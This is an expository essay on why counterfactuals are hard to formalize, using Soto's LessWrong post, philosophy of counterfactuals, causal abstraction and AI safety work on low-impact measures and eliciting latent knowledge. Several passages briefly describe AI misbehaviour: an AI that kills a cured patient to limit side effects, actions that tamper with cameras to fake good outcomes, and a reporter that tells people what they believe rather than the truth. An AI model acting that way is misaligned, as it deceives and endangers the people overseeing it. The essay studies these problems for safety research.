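# Martín Soto's argument that counterfactuals resist formalization

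## What the post claims and why a theory of counterfactuals was wanted

Martín Soto's *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* (2023) is a short essay on why it is hard to build a formal theory of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Soto argues that people form such claims by changing variables in their heads, and that these variables do not match definite physical states. Soto concludes that the hard part of a theory is working out which physical states a human concept refers to.

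Martín Soto, a graduate student in mathematical logic, posted the essay on 3 March 2023 on LessWrong, a forum for writing on reasoning and AI safety. Soto wrote it during SERI MATS 3.0, a research programme for people entering AI safety. The essay drew little notice, with 14 points and 6 comments on a November 2024 copy of Soto's author page. The same page lists a February 2024 essay on decision theory with 128 points and 43 comments.

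### Changing a variable and rerunning the model

Soto gives the example of a picnic that went well yesterday, when it was sunny. To work out how it would have gone in the rain, a person switches "yesterday's weather" from sunny to rainy and works out the result again. In Soto's terms, the person changes a latent variable, meaning a quantity inside the mental model, and reruns a computation.

Causal models make this procedure exact. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Three variables are enough here (the air pressure is an addition to Soto's example):

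- weather = rainy if the pressure is low, sunny if it is high
- picnic = ruined if the weather is rainy, good if it is sunny

Yesterday the pressure was high, so the weather was sunny and the picnic was good. An intervention, written do(), sets a variable directly. The operation do(weather = rainy) replaces the first equation with "weather = rainy" and leaves the second unchanged. When the model is rerun, the picnic is ruined. The pressure stays high, because setting the weather directly removes its dependence on its usual causes.

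Someone who instead learned from the newspaper that it had rained yesterday would conclude that the pressure had been low. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do() notation distinguishes intervening to make it rain from learning that it rained. In the counterfactual, everything about yesterday that does not depend on the weather, such as the guest list, also keeps its actual value, so the answer is about yesterday's picnic and not picnics in general.

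Inside the model, the counterfactual has a definite answer that takes two lines to compute. Soto's doubts concern the world outside the model, since "rainy" in a person's head corresponds to no single arrangement of air and water. The missing step is ontology identification, which means matching the concepts of one description to those of another. Soto notes that AI safety researchers mostly use the term for matching an AI's concepts to human ones, but he uses it for matching human concepts to physical reality. He still considers human counterfactuals meaningful. They draw on regularities that people have found in the world, and someone who imagines the rained-out picnic may remember to check the forecast next time.

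### The flooded workshop

The first use Soto names for a good theory of counterfactuals is a low-impact measure for corrigible AI. A corrigible AI is, roughly, one that its operators can correct or switch off. A low-impact measure scores how much a plan disturbs the world, so that the AI can prefer plans that disturb it less. *Low impact*, a reference page on the idea, illustrates the worry with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The apprentice wants a full cauldron and gets self-replicating broomsticks that keep overfilling it, perhaps because every extra bucket makes it a little more certain that the cauldron is full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron and disturb everything else as little as it could.

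Soto explains the idea by quoting a passage about a flooded workshop from a work of fiction. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that he was writing a list of principles for a co-written online novel. In the novel, an invented civilization would build these principles into an AI meant for one limited task. He gave himself an afternoon to write the list and challenged readers to do better. In the entry on low impact, he writes that a flooded workshop changes many things that need not change when someone fills a cauldron, "averaged over a lot of ways of filling the cauldron". Yudkowsky regards low impact as his own idea but not as much of an achievement, and he calls ideas of this kind "cheap to me to propose, harder to solve before the world ends".

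Soto adds one remark to the quotation: the natural way to carry out this averaging requires counterfactuals. Neither Soto nor Yudkowsky writes the calculation out, but a simple version is easy to supply. Take n ways of filling the cauldron and a list of features of the world. Let f(w) be the value that feature f would have if the AI filled the cauldron in way w. The baseline for that feature is the average over all the ways,

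b(f) = [f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)] / n,

and the penalty for a plan p is the sum, over all the features, of the distance between f(p) and b(f).

Suppose there are ten ways of filling the cauldron, one of which floods the workshop, and two features, "cauldron full" and "floor under water", each counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. The cauldron ends up full in all ten cases, so the baseline for that feature is 1 and it adds nothing to the penalty for any successful plan. The baseline for the floor is 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1 for carrying a bucket from the well and 0.9 for flooding the workshop. An AI that minimizes the penalty therefore uses the bucket. Calculating these baselines requires knowing what would happen under each of the ten plans, at least nine of which the AI will never carry out.

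Averaging is attractive because it does not count the intended result as an impact. An earlier proposal, in Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), does. They give the AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty matters. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. A full cauldron is an impact relative to that world, so they have to design loopholes that let the AI still do something useful.

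Yudkowsky lists a grimmer case, in which an AI cures a patient's cancer and then makes sure the patient dies, to limit the cure's wider effects. If the penalty were measured against an average over many ways of curing cancer, that average would include the years of ordinary life that follow a cure. Killing the patient would then raise the penalty, provided that most of those ways leave the patient alive.

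Armstrong and Levinstein also show a difficulty with avoiding counterfactuals. They suggest sending the AI's start signal down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. "The AI is off" then has a nonzero probability, so they can ask what the world is likely to be like given that the signal failed, instead of what it would have been like if the signal had failed. But they point out in a footnote that engineers whose machine fails to start will probably try again. The baseline then becomes a world with puzzled engineers and a second attempt, rather than the intended world without an AI. In another footnote, they grant that counterfactual suppositions may work better for a designer who cares about what the AI causes, but they set these aside for simplicity.

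So there was a use for a theory of counterfactuals. But the cauldron calculation also needs two inputs that nobody has specified, and a theory that supplied only the values f(w) would provide neither.

One is the set of ways to fill the cauldron. If six of the ten ways flood the room, the baseline for the floor rises to 0.6. The penalty is then 0.6 for the bucket and 0.4 for the flood, so the AI floods the workshop. Whether flooding is common depends on whether we count only the ways a sensible person would think of or, say, every physical process that ends with water in the cauldron. Only the first count gives the verdict that Yudkowsky takes for granted in his sentence, and it relies on human ideas of what counts as a normal way to do something.

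The other is the list of features. If it leaves out "floor under water", the bucket and the flood both score zero. If it includes the exact position of every water molecule, every plan lies far from the average, and the flood adds comparatively little to the sum. Armstrong and Levinstein also met this difficulty. They write that everything has an impact from a physical point of view, and that it hardly matters if the atoms of the US president end up slightly to the left of where they would have been.

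Their remedy is to use millions or billions of very different variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. They hope that no AI could gain great power without changing some of them. The variables need not be precise. This is a reasonable way to guard against an AI taking over the world, but a wet workshop floor would change none of the variables they name. They also have to exclude by hand any variable tied too closely to the AI's being on, such as its own electricity consumption.

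Yudkowsky saw this part of the problem. In the entry on low impact, he warns that the idea is much easier to name than to put into mathematics, because the AI will be learning its own model of a complicated world, and its designers must define "impact" before they know that model's ontology (its stock of basic concepts). They cannot write "floor" into the list of features if they do not know what will represent a floor in the model. This gap is between the designers' concepts and the AI's, whereas Soto describes one between human concepts and physical reality, which would remain even if a person did the whole calculation by hand.

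### Evidence that people rerun a model

Soto offers no evidence that people answer counterfactual questions by changing a variable and rerunning a model, but psychologists have collected a fair amount. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, describes the process almost as Soto does, saying that to simulate a counterfactual a person needs a mental model of the situation, the ability to intervene on it, and the capacity to play out the consequences.

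Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) report the main experiments in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*. Participants watched short animations, seen from above, in which ball A hit ball B, which then went through a gate or missed it. In a preliminary study with 18 clips, 41 people judged whether B would have gone through the gate if A had not been there. Another 41 judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it from doing so. The two groups' average answers rose and fell together almost perfectly, with a correlation of .96.

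The clips behind that result also differed in what actually happened, so people might have judged causation from the visible collision alone. Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore made pairs of clips in which the balls moved in exactly the same way and only the counterfactual differed. In one clip, a brick would have stopped ball B even if ball A had been absent. In the other, the brick was out of the way. Participants judged that A had prevented B from going through the gate only in the second clip. Switching a teleport on or off, without moving anything on the screen, had the same kind of effect, although nobody has everyday experience of teleports.

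In this experiment 82 people answered both kinds of question, and the correlation between their counterfactual and causal judgments was .95. It was .99 for those who took the counterfactual questions first and .92 for those who took the causal questions first. The lower figure is more informative, because the counterfactual-first group had already watched replays of each clip with ball A removed before judging causes.

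How people arrive at the counterfactual answer matters more for Soto's premise than the link between counterfactuals and causes. The researchers compared people's judgments with a computer simulation that removes ball A, lets B roll on, and nudges B's direction at random from the moment the balls would have collided. In one clip, B went through the gate in 572 of 1,000 runs. The share of successful runs correlated at .96 with people's average confidence, but only at .86 without the random nudges. People's answers look like the output of an approximate model that they run forward with some error. With three balls and 32 clips, the correlation was .86, and the best-fitting simulation had about twice as much noise.

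Eye movements show the process more directly. *Eye-tracking causality* (Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) analysed the eye movements of 30 people, ten for each of three questions. When people were asked what would have happened, 22% of their eye movements before the collision landed near the path B would have taken without A. The share was 23% when they were asked about causes, with no mention of counterfactuals, but only 6% when they just had to judge how well B had hit or missed the gate.

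The groups were small, and the researchers concede that people who glance before the collision are, strictly, predicting what B would do without A, not looking back at what it would have done. They reply that this was the best moment to gather the information people needed for their later judgment, which seems fair. Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2024) had people mentally replay events from a ball-shooting game while looking at a blank screen, and found that their eyes followed the events they were imagining, whether actual or counterfactual.

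So the premise is well supported for colliding balls. Gerstenberg's model adapts Pearl's do() into an operation called remove(), which takes an object out of a simulated scene, whereas do() sets a variable in a system of equations. But a billiard ball is close to the easiest case for Soto's opponents, because "Ball A is present" corresponds to one definite piece of the scene, and removing that piece leaves the rest intact.

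Gerstenberg considers it an open question how people choose the right intervention. With colliding balls the choice is often fairly straightforward. People who see ball A knock ball B into the gate consider what would have happened without ball A. But he notes that the choice is often unclear when the case involves people instead of balls. To judge whether a helper made a difference, one can imagine the helper absent, present with other intentions, or replaced by somebody else. The law uses two such tests, asking what would have happened but for the defendant's act and how a reasonable person would have acted in the defendant's place.

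## Why changing the physical world does not settle what people mean

Rerunning a mental model gives an answer about the model. In *Why are counterfactuals elusive?*, Soto grants that one class of counterfactuals can be answered using physics directly, without such a model. A physical counterfactual replaces one chunk of atoms with a different one and applies the laws of physics from there. The replacement breaks those laws, but this causes no mathematical problem. Soto compares it to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Anyone can stop the game, flip some cells by hand and restart it, and the rule determines everything that follows.

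Soto cautions in a footnote that the true laws may describe the world with wave functions instead of particle positions. "Rearrange these atoms" would then not fully specify the new state, and the exact question would be what happens if one wave function suddenly became another. Soto adds that the laws must be able to run from any state their language can express, which is not mathematically guaranteed. Neither point undermines the argument, which needs only some exact state and a law that determines what happens after the change.

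### The cloud and the election

Suppose we replace a block of clear air above the picnic with a block that contains a rain cloud. It rains, but the guests are also frightened because they saw a cloud appear out of nowhere. People who wonder how the picnic would have gone in the rain don't have this scenario in mind. Soto concedes that we can sometimes add the cloud while no one is looking, but he thinks most cases have no similar fix, especially when the concepts are messier than "rainy".

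His messier case is the question "What if Mr. Smith had won the last election?" One could change only the final vote count, but then it would no longer match the ballots, and somebody may discover the mistake. One could change people's votes but not their minds, but then they would be surprised to have voted for Smith. Or one could change their minds as well. That requires many further decisions, such as which voters to change and how long ago they began supporting Smith, and each decision alters something else that the questioner may have wanted to keep.

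Philosophers have known a version of this difficulty since 1947, when Nelson Goodman asked which facts we carry over into a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of an unstruck match. When we say "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", we assume that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room. We can't also assume that the match stayed unlit, although that is also a fact. Goodman wanted to keep only the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, but that rule is circular because it relies on a counterfactual to explain counterfactuals.

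Soto writes that the physical counterfactual will often be "under-determined", and then that perhaps none will match what the person had in mind. If many physical changes fit the question, a theory needs a way to choose among them or combine them, but this will not help if none fits. Soto supports the second, stronger claim mostly with changes made at the last moment, like the cloud and the altered count, so it matters whether an earlier change would better match what the person meant.

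### Smaller and earlier changes

The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of counterfactuals, proposed such a change in the 1970s. On his theory, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happened. Judging similarity in the everyday way gives bad results. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would presumably have been a nuclear war, yet a world where he presses it and a wire fails looks much more like ours. Lewis therefore ranked the criteria for similarity. Avoiding large and widespread breaches of natural law matters most, followed by keeping as much of history as possible exactly as it was, and then by avoiding even small breaches. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing.

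In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Cian Dorr (2016) applies this to someone who might have blinked once more than they did. History runs exactly as it did until a few seconds before the extra blink, when a tiny violation of the laws of nature occurs, probably inside the person's head. Ordinary physics then produces the blink.

The same approach avoids Soto's strange cloud. Some days before the picnic, a little air over the ocean moves in a way the laws of physics forbid. The disturbance grows into a weather front, and on the day of the picnic the clouds drift in from the west as usual. In the election example, a tiny violation of those laws in the brain of Smith's opponent makes her lose her temper in a debate. Some voters then switch to Smith for ordinary reasons, and the ballots match the count. So Soto's examples do not rule out a physical change that fits what people mean.

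They still support the weaker claim, because Lewis's reply leaves open which breach occurs and when. If the breach comes early, the forecast predicts rain and the friends may move the picnic indoors. If it comes late, the forecast predicts sun and they get soaked. Timing aside, a breach in one place might bring drizzle, while a breach in another might bring a thunderstorm. The question "How would the picnic have gone in the rain?" does not specify the breach, the forecast or the kind of rain.

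Dorr thinks we can do without the breach. If the laws are deterministic, they and the complete past together fix everything that happens, so an extra blink requires either a different past or a broken law. Lewis accepts a broken law. Dorr instead holds that if you had blinked, history would have been different all the way back, but the differences would have been microscopic until shortly before the blink.

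Lewis had doubted that such histories exist, because small differences grow into large ones. Dorr replies that in the deterministic theories physicists take seriously, nearby starting states stay close together for a while, so a history that starts close enough to ours will match it as closely as one likes for any finite time. Dorr adds that small differences do eventually grow, so the histories that match ours until a given moment differ widely afterwards, and some of them almost certainly contain the blink. The atmosphere is chaotic in this way, so it is easy to find such a history for a rainy picnic.

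His main argument against breaches of law concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a law that is true. If any change in the circumstances would have required a breach, then Frank's life's work would have been a mistake had someone given him a glass of water during a debate, which is hard to believe. An altered past has no similarly implausible consequence, since nobody's career depends on the exact position of every particle in the early universe.

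Dorr's puzzle also shows that Soto's stronger claim is true when someone insists on keeping both the exact past and the exact laws of a deterministic world, because no alternative history has both. But people seldom insist on this. For example, "If John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months" relies on John's recent breakfasts, which microscopic differences in the past would not change.

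Backtracking means letting the past differ so that an event has ordinary causes, and people do it selectively. Dorr borrows the example of a man at a tenth-floor window, who can say that if he had jumped, he would have been killed, or that he would have jumped only if someone had put up a safety net. Each remark is reasonable in the right conversation, but they cannot both be true in the same one.

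The time needed to bring about the change matters too. Suppose someone says that if a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, the United States would have been left without a president. A comet would take weeks or years to arrive, so astronomers would probably have seen it and the government would have evacuated. Dorr allows us either to judge the remark false or to hold the Earth's recent history fixed, including what the astronomers observed, and accept some very unlikely events that hid the comet from them. He thinks the choice depends on the context of the conversation. Physics allows both the history where the comet is seen and the one where it stays hidden, but does not determine which one the speaker meant, which is close to Soto's point.

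Lewis's ranking does determine the timing. Worlds rank higher the longer they exactly match actual history, so the small breach of natural law should come as late as possible. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), Alan Hájek gives the example that he did not click his fingers last year. Lewis's ranking implies that if he had clicked them at some time that year, he would have done so at midnight on New Year's Eve, since that keeps the most history intact. The same reasoning gives a worse result for the picnic, implying that if it had rained at some time yesterday, it would have rained just before midnight and the picnic would have gone well.

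Hájek objects more broadly to the phrase "most similar world". Suppose you arrived a minute early for an appointment. In the most similar world where you got lost, getting lost delayed you by only a minute, so "if you had got lost, you would have arrived on time" comes out true. But the most likely way of getting lost may have been to miss a turn-off, which would have caused a long delay. Hájek would instead consider a time shortly, but not too shortly, before the event, when things could still have gone either way, and ask what the chance of the outcome was then, given the event.

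This approach suits an under-determined question because it weighs the many ways it might have rained instead of choosing one. But Hájek holds that a plain "would have" is true only if the chance was 1, so he counts most everyday counterfactuals as false, though often close to true. Someone must also still choose the time to go back to. The rain may come with a forecast if we go back to a week before the picnic, but not if we go back to an hour before. Hájek says every theory of counterfactuals faces this problem.

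Causal models face the same problem. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a case from Jonathan Bennett in which a dam bursts and sweeps away the cars on a valley road. Let E be 1 if cars entered the road a moment earlier, R be 1 if cars are on it when the water arrives, and I be 1 if there is an inquiry into vanished cars. A plausible equation is I = E × (1 − R). In fact, E and R were both 1. The intervention do(R = 0) cuts R off from its usual causes, so it clears the road but leaves E at 1, and I becomes 1. The model therefore predicts an inquiry into vanished cars, when we meant only that nobody had driven that way.

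### When the choice makes a difference

Researchers in causal inference have studied the same problem in a form simple enough to calculate. They call an intervention on a high-level variable ambiguous when one can make it through several low-level changes that have different effects. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues recount the standard example, total cholesterol, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Experimenters put patients on diets that raised or lowered their total cholesterol to see how this affected heart disease. Some found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and the medical consensus is that LDL is harmful and HDL protective.

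Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose each extra unit of LDL changes a patient's risk score by +0.3, and each extra unit of HDL changes it by −0.2. There are many ways to raise the total by 20:

| How the total rises by 20 | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDL only | +20 | 0 | +6 |
| HDL only | 0 | +20 | −4 |
| Both equally | +10 | +10 | +1 |

The question "What would this patient's risk have been if her total had been 20 higher?" therefore has no single answer until someone decides which change it refers to. Even a perfect understanding of blood chemistry would not settle that.

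Rubenstein and colleagues state exactly when a high-level model avoids this. Let i be a permitted low-level intervention, such as a particular diet, and ω(i) the high-level intervention that corresponds to it, such as "raise the total by 20". Let τ be the rule for calculating the high-level variables from the low-level ones. There are then two ways to predict the result. One can carry out i in the detailed model and summarize the outcome with τ, or carry out ω(i) in the high-level model directly. The models are consistent if both routes give the same probabilities for every permitted i:

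τ(P under do(i)) = P under do(ω(i)).

They also require every high-level intervention to have at least one low-level counterpart, and interventions that build on one another in the detailed model to do so in the simpler one. Total cholesterol fails because the first two rows of the table correspond to the same high-level intervention but lead to different risks.

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) say that modelers should not merge several variables into their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. They also consider the 2017 definition too loose, because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω can hide real differences between two models. In their stricter version, τ determines which interventions correspond.

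One of their examples resembles the Mr. Smith case. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements, and 99 people vote, in three groups of 33. Within each group, everyone has the same probability of voting yes after any given choice of advertisements. A simpler model that keeps only the group totals and the winner is consistent with the detailed one, as long as the only permitted interventions are on the advertisements. If we could also change voter 3's ballot by hand, it would be unclear what that corresponds to in the simpler model. So "What if the campaign had run the second advertisement?" has a definite answer in terms of probabilities, but "What if the other side had won?" requires setting the result directly, which the model does not permit.

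Averages show how a high-level variable can pass. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that one can replace many causes and many effects by their averages, in a linear model, if every cause has the same total influence on the effects. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, a November 2026 paper on data averaged over geographical areas, gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for linear models in which the parts do not affect one another. Let part i have weight wᵢ and let βᵢ be the effect of one unit there. An intervention on the average is well defined if and only if there is one number b such that

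Σ wᵢβᵢsᵢ = b Σ wᵢsᵢ

for every permitted change s, where sᵢ is the change in part i. In words, permitted changes that shift the average equally must have equal effects.

If every low-level change is permitted, this holds only when all the parts have the same effect. If the only permitted change moves every part by the same amount, it always holds, and b is the weighted average of the effects. Huang's example has two equally weighted parts with effects 2 and 0. Lowering the average by 1 lowers the outcome by 1 if both parts fall by 1, by 2 if only the first part falls, and not at all if only the second falls. In the cholesterol case, a rule that LDL and HDL must rise equally would leave only the last row of the table, giving an answer of +1.

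Soto's diagnosis can be made more precise. Many physical states fit "rainy", but this is harmless if they all give the same answer, and whether they do depends on the question. Nearly any downpour at lunchtime ruins a picnic, whether it comes from a weather front or from a cloud that appeared out of nowhere. But the two differ on whether the guests would have been frightened, so we have to exclude the cloud from nowhere before that question has an answer. Temperature rarely causes this problem. When someone heats a gas in a sealed container, the pressure it settles at depends on how much energy the molecules gained, and practically never on which molecules gained it.

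Part of Soto's point still holds, because something has to determine which low-level changes are permitted. In the cholesterol example, that may be the diets doctors can prescribe. In the picnic example, it is a tacit sense of how rain normally arrives, which comes from the person asking.

Rubenstein and colleagues considered only the probable effects of interventions, not counterfactuals. Those effects are not enough to answer a counterfactual question about yesterday's picnic, which holds yesterday's particular circumstances fixed. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) use a stricter condition that covers such questions in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. The two models must agree for each setting of the background circumstances and for every low-level way of carrying out the high-level change.

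The researchers also turned the condition into a measure. It samples low-level versions of a high-level change and records how far the two models' results differ. It also changes the low-level variables that an explanation leaves out, to check that they make no difference. The researchers compared it with more than thirty other measures on ten simulated systems, each with an accepted high-level explanation and some deliberately broken versions. Their measure distinguished the good explanations from the broken ones in every system, and its value could stabilize after as few as 30 sampled interventions. But it requires a rule for translating low-level states into high-level ones, and the researchers wrote that rule by hand for each of the ten systems.

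## Soto's recipe for translating a human counterfactual, and where it breaks

Soto also sketches how to turn a human counterfactual into a statement about physical reality, supposing that somebody had already solved ontology identification. He gives it only a few lines, so some of the details below are filled in. A worldstate w is a complete physical state of the world. A mindstate m assigns a value to every variable in a person's causal model, for example "weather = sunny, picnic = good". The recipe has five steps:

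1. Assume a solution to ontology identification in the form P(m | w), the probability of each mindstate given each worldstate.
2. Add a prior P(w), which says how probable each worldstate is before we know anything about the person's mind.
3. Reverse the mapping with Bayes' rule: P(w | m) = P(m | w) P(w) / Σ P(m | w′) P(w′), where the sum runs over all worldstates w′.
4. Take the person's actual mindstate and apply do(weather = rainy). This gives a new mindstate m*, in which the picnic is ruined.
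5. Condition on m*. The answer is P(w | m*), a probability distribution over worldstates.

A prior over mindstates usually can't replace the prior over worldstates in step 2, although Soto writes that it would work as well. There are far more worldstates than mindstates, so many priors over worldstates imply the same probabilities for the mindstates, and applying Bayes' rule requires knowing which of those priors is right.

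The recipe's main merit comes from the prior. A cloud that appeared out of nowhere would also make people register rain, but such states are so improbable compared with ordinary weather fronts that they get almost no weight, and nobody has to exclude them by hand. Because the answer is a distribution, nobody has to pick one arrangement of droplets as the rainy state either.

The causal reasoning, however, happens entirely in step 4, inside the person's model. The new mindstate already contains "picnic = ruined", and step 5 only selects worlds that match it. Suppose the park has a pavilion the person has forgotten. Conditioning on m* then shifts weight towards worlds where the pavilion was locked, or where something else spoiled the day. The recipe translates what the person thinks would have happened, so it cannot show that the person is wrong. One could instead leave the picnic out of m*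 and let the laws of physics determine how it went in each rainy world.

### A worked example

In an invented example, rain has a prior probability of 0.2, and the person registers the weather correctly 90% of the time, whether or not it rains. Yesterday was sunny, but the altered mindstate is "it rained".

| Worldstate | Prior | Chance that the person registers rain | Product | Probability after conditioning |
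|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 69% |
| It stayed dry | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31% |

Rain gets 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. The other 31% consists of worlds where the day was dry and the person is mistaken.

The example can also include a coin that lies heads up in a drawer. The person has no variable for the coin, so the mindstate contains no information about it, and its probability of heads returns to 50%.

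The recipe fails in the same way even when we change nothing. Conditioning on the actual mindstate, "it was sunny", gives sun a probability of 0.72/0.74, about 97%, and leaves the coin at 50%. But yesterday was in fact sunny and the coin lay heads up, so the coin should still be heads up in the counterfactual where yesterday was sunny.

### Worlds where people only believe that it rained

Someone who asks about a rainy picnic wants to know about worlds where it rains, not worlds where it stays dry and the guests are confused about the weather. The best reply is to reinterpret P(m | w) as the probability that m correctly describes w, given what the person's concepts mean, rather than the probability that the person's brain would be in state m. In clear cases this raises the 90% to 100% and excludes the worlds where people are mistaken.

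Probabilities between 0 and 1 can then represent borderline cases. If a quarter of rainy days bring only a drizzle, and "rainy" has a 50% chance of applying to a drizzle, the altered mindstate assigns downpours a probability of 0.15/0.175, or about 86%, and drizzles 14%. This reading also fits Soto's purpose, since he introduces the mapping as a solution to ontology identification, which ought to match concepts to reality and exclude people's errors.

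But it is hard to learn such a mapping from examples, because people's judgments include their errors. AI safety researchers know this difficulty from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes training a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then searching for actions that lead to good-looking futures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The aim is to get the model to report what it has in effect worked out about the tampering. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls this closely related to ontology identification.

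In the standard example, the camera films a diamond, and people train a "reporter", the part of the system that answers questions, on simple situations they can judge. Two kinds of reporter then do equally well. A direct translator answers from the AI's model of where the diamond is. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training gives the AI no reason to tell the questioner the truth rather than what the questioner thinks is true.

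The two readings of P(m | w) also differ only on days when people get the weather wrong. When people are right, both readings fit, so however many such days we observe, we can't tell which mapping we have learned. We would need days when people were wrong, labelled as wrong by someone who already knew what "rainy" applies to.

People correct themselves when they learn more. Someone who concludes from a wet pavement that it rained will withdraw the claim on hearing about a burst pipe. The best available definition of correct application is therefore probably what the person would say if fully informed. But that definition relies on a counterfactual, which is what the recipe was supposed to explain.

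The reinterpretation also affects variables that match nothing in the world, which Soto thinks people sometimes have. Someone who believes in a household ghost might say that if the ghost had been angry, the vase would have fallen. If P(m | w) is about brains, the recipe returns worlds where the believer is frightened. If it is about correct application, no worldstate fits and the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero, so the recipe gives no answer, which seems better.

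### Facts that the person has no variable for

Reinterpreting the mapping doesn't solve the problem of the coin in the drawer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter with much the same defect. It uses the AI's internal state only as a random seed for picking a possible world consistent with what the human observed. Its answers could be varied and coherent without being about the actual world.

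Losing such facts would matter for the low-impact measure that Soto wanted a theory for. Suppose its list of features includes "coin lies heads up". The coin is heads, and no ordinary way of filling a cauldron disturbs it, so the baseline should be 1 and a plan that turns the coin over should get a penalty of 1. With the recipe's 50%, the baseline is 0.5. Leaving the coin alone and turning it over then both get a penalty of 0.5, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

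The obvious repair is to condition on the actual facts as well as m*, but this brings back Goodman's problem because those facts include the grass being dry.

A more promising repair restricts the prior to worldstates that could have developed from the world as it was at some earlier time, say five days before the picnic, give or take microscopic differences. A coin that has lain in the drawer for a month then stays heads, while rain remains possible because the atmosphere is chaotic. But somebody must still choose the starting time, as in Hájek's approach. The repair also doesn't hold fixed the facts that arose after that time. If a stranger in another city flipped a coin at lunchtime and got heads, the probability of heads may return to 50%, although most people would say that rain over the park would have made no difference to the flip.

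### A dry forecast and a wet picnic

The new mindstate can also keep too much of the old one. After do(weather = rainy), the pressure in the person's model is still high, so a forecast that depends on the pressure stays dry. The new mindstate is then "dry forecast, rain, ruined picnic", and under the recipe we look for worlds that would produce that combination.

Suppose forecasters predict dry weather before 95% of dry days and 10% of rainy days, and the person always remembers the forecast correctly. If we ignore the picnic and keep the other numbers the same, rain gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018, and a dry day gets 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.076. The probability of rain falls from 69% to 19%. Somebody who asks what would have happened in the rain therefore gets an answer that is mostly about dry days, because the mindstate is more likely to come from a mistaken picnicker than from a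 failed forecast.

Reading the mapping as correct application excludes the dry days, but leaves days when it rains under high pressure and the forecasters missed it. The problem gets worse the more a person knows. A meteorologist's variables for radar, humidity and satellite images all still indicate a clear day after do(weather = rainy). Hardly any ordinary weather fits that mindstate, so the cloud from nowhere, which the prior was supposed to suppress, becomes more probable again.

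The best reply is that people need not intervene on the weather itself. They can backtrack and set the pressure to low, and their model then predicts both rain and a forecast of rain. Or they can leave the forecast out of the mindstate before conditioning on it. Both are sensible, and in conversation people seem to do one or the other without effort. But the coin example required holding more fixed and the forecast example requires holding less, and P(m | w) doesn't specify how much to hold fixed. Even with a complete solution to ontology identification, the recipe would still need a rule for this, so Soto's essay somewhat understates what a theory of counterfactuals needs.

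### Pressure, particles and other minds

Soto's own reservation is about step 1. He suspects that the mapping from worldstates to mindstates contains a lot of accidental detail about how human brains evolved and learned, "especially if Natural Abstractions fails". A natural abstraction is a concept that we would expect many different observers to arrive at because of how the world is structured. If "rainy" is one, much of the mapping follows from facts about weather. Otherwise, writing down the mapping also requires describing the peculiarities of the people who use the word.

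The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has done the most to develop the idea, and Soto questioned him about it in a written conversation in February 2024. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful concept only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about the exact position of one gas particle would have no use for it. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that pressure, temperature and volume summarize almost all the information in a gas's current state that is useful for predicting its state much later, which includes the particle's position at that time.

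Soto objected at first that knowing the pressure does not help to find the particle, because a given pressure is compatible with the particle being almost anywhere. Wentworth answered that observers are not free to choose what they track. Their measurements have limited precision and the gas is chaotic, so unless they measure the particles with extreme precision, they cannot predict where the particle will be much later any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. Soto then concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that natural abstractions depend on the observer after all, because an observer with different senses would start from different measurements and might need a different summary.

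They then discussed whether this matters in practice. Soto imagined an AI that came to care about some molecular pattern and whose concepts shifted to track it, so that researchers looking inside could no longer understand them. Wentworth replied that some goals favor general intelligence. If players learn only late in a game what counts as winning, they benefit from gathering resources and information early and building tools with many uses. An agent shaped by such goals learns many concepts and can pick up new ones when it needs them. Wentworth thinks humans are like this, and that they could pick up basically any natural abstraction if they focused on it.

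Soto restated the point with his own example. Human eyes cannot see infrared, but people built thermal cameras and can now reason about patterns of heat almost as if they saw them. Agents that keep extending their senses in this way should end up with similar concepts, wherever they started. Soto found that expectation reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments, because he thought the important question was how much the concepts converge.

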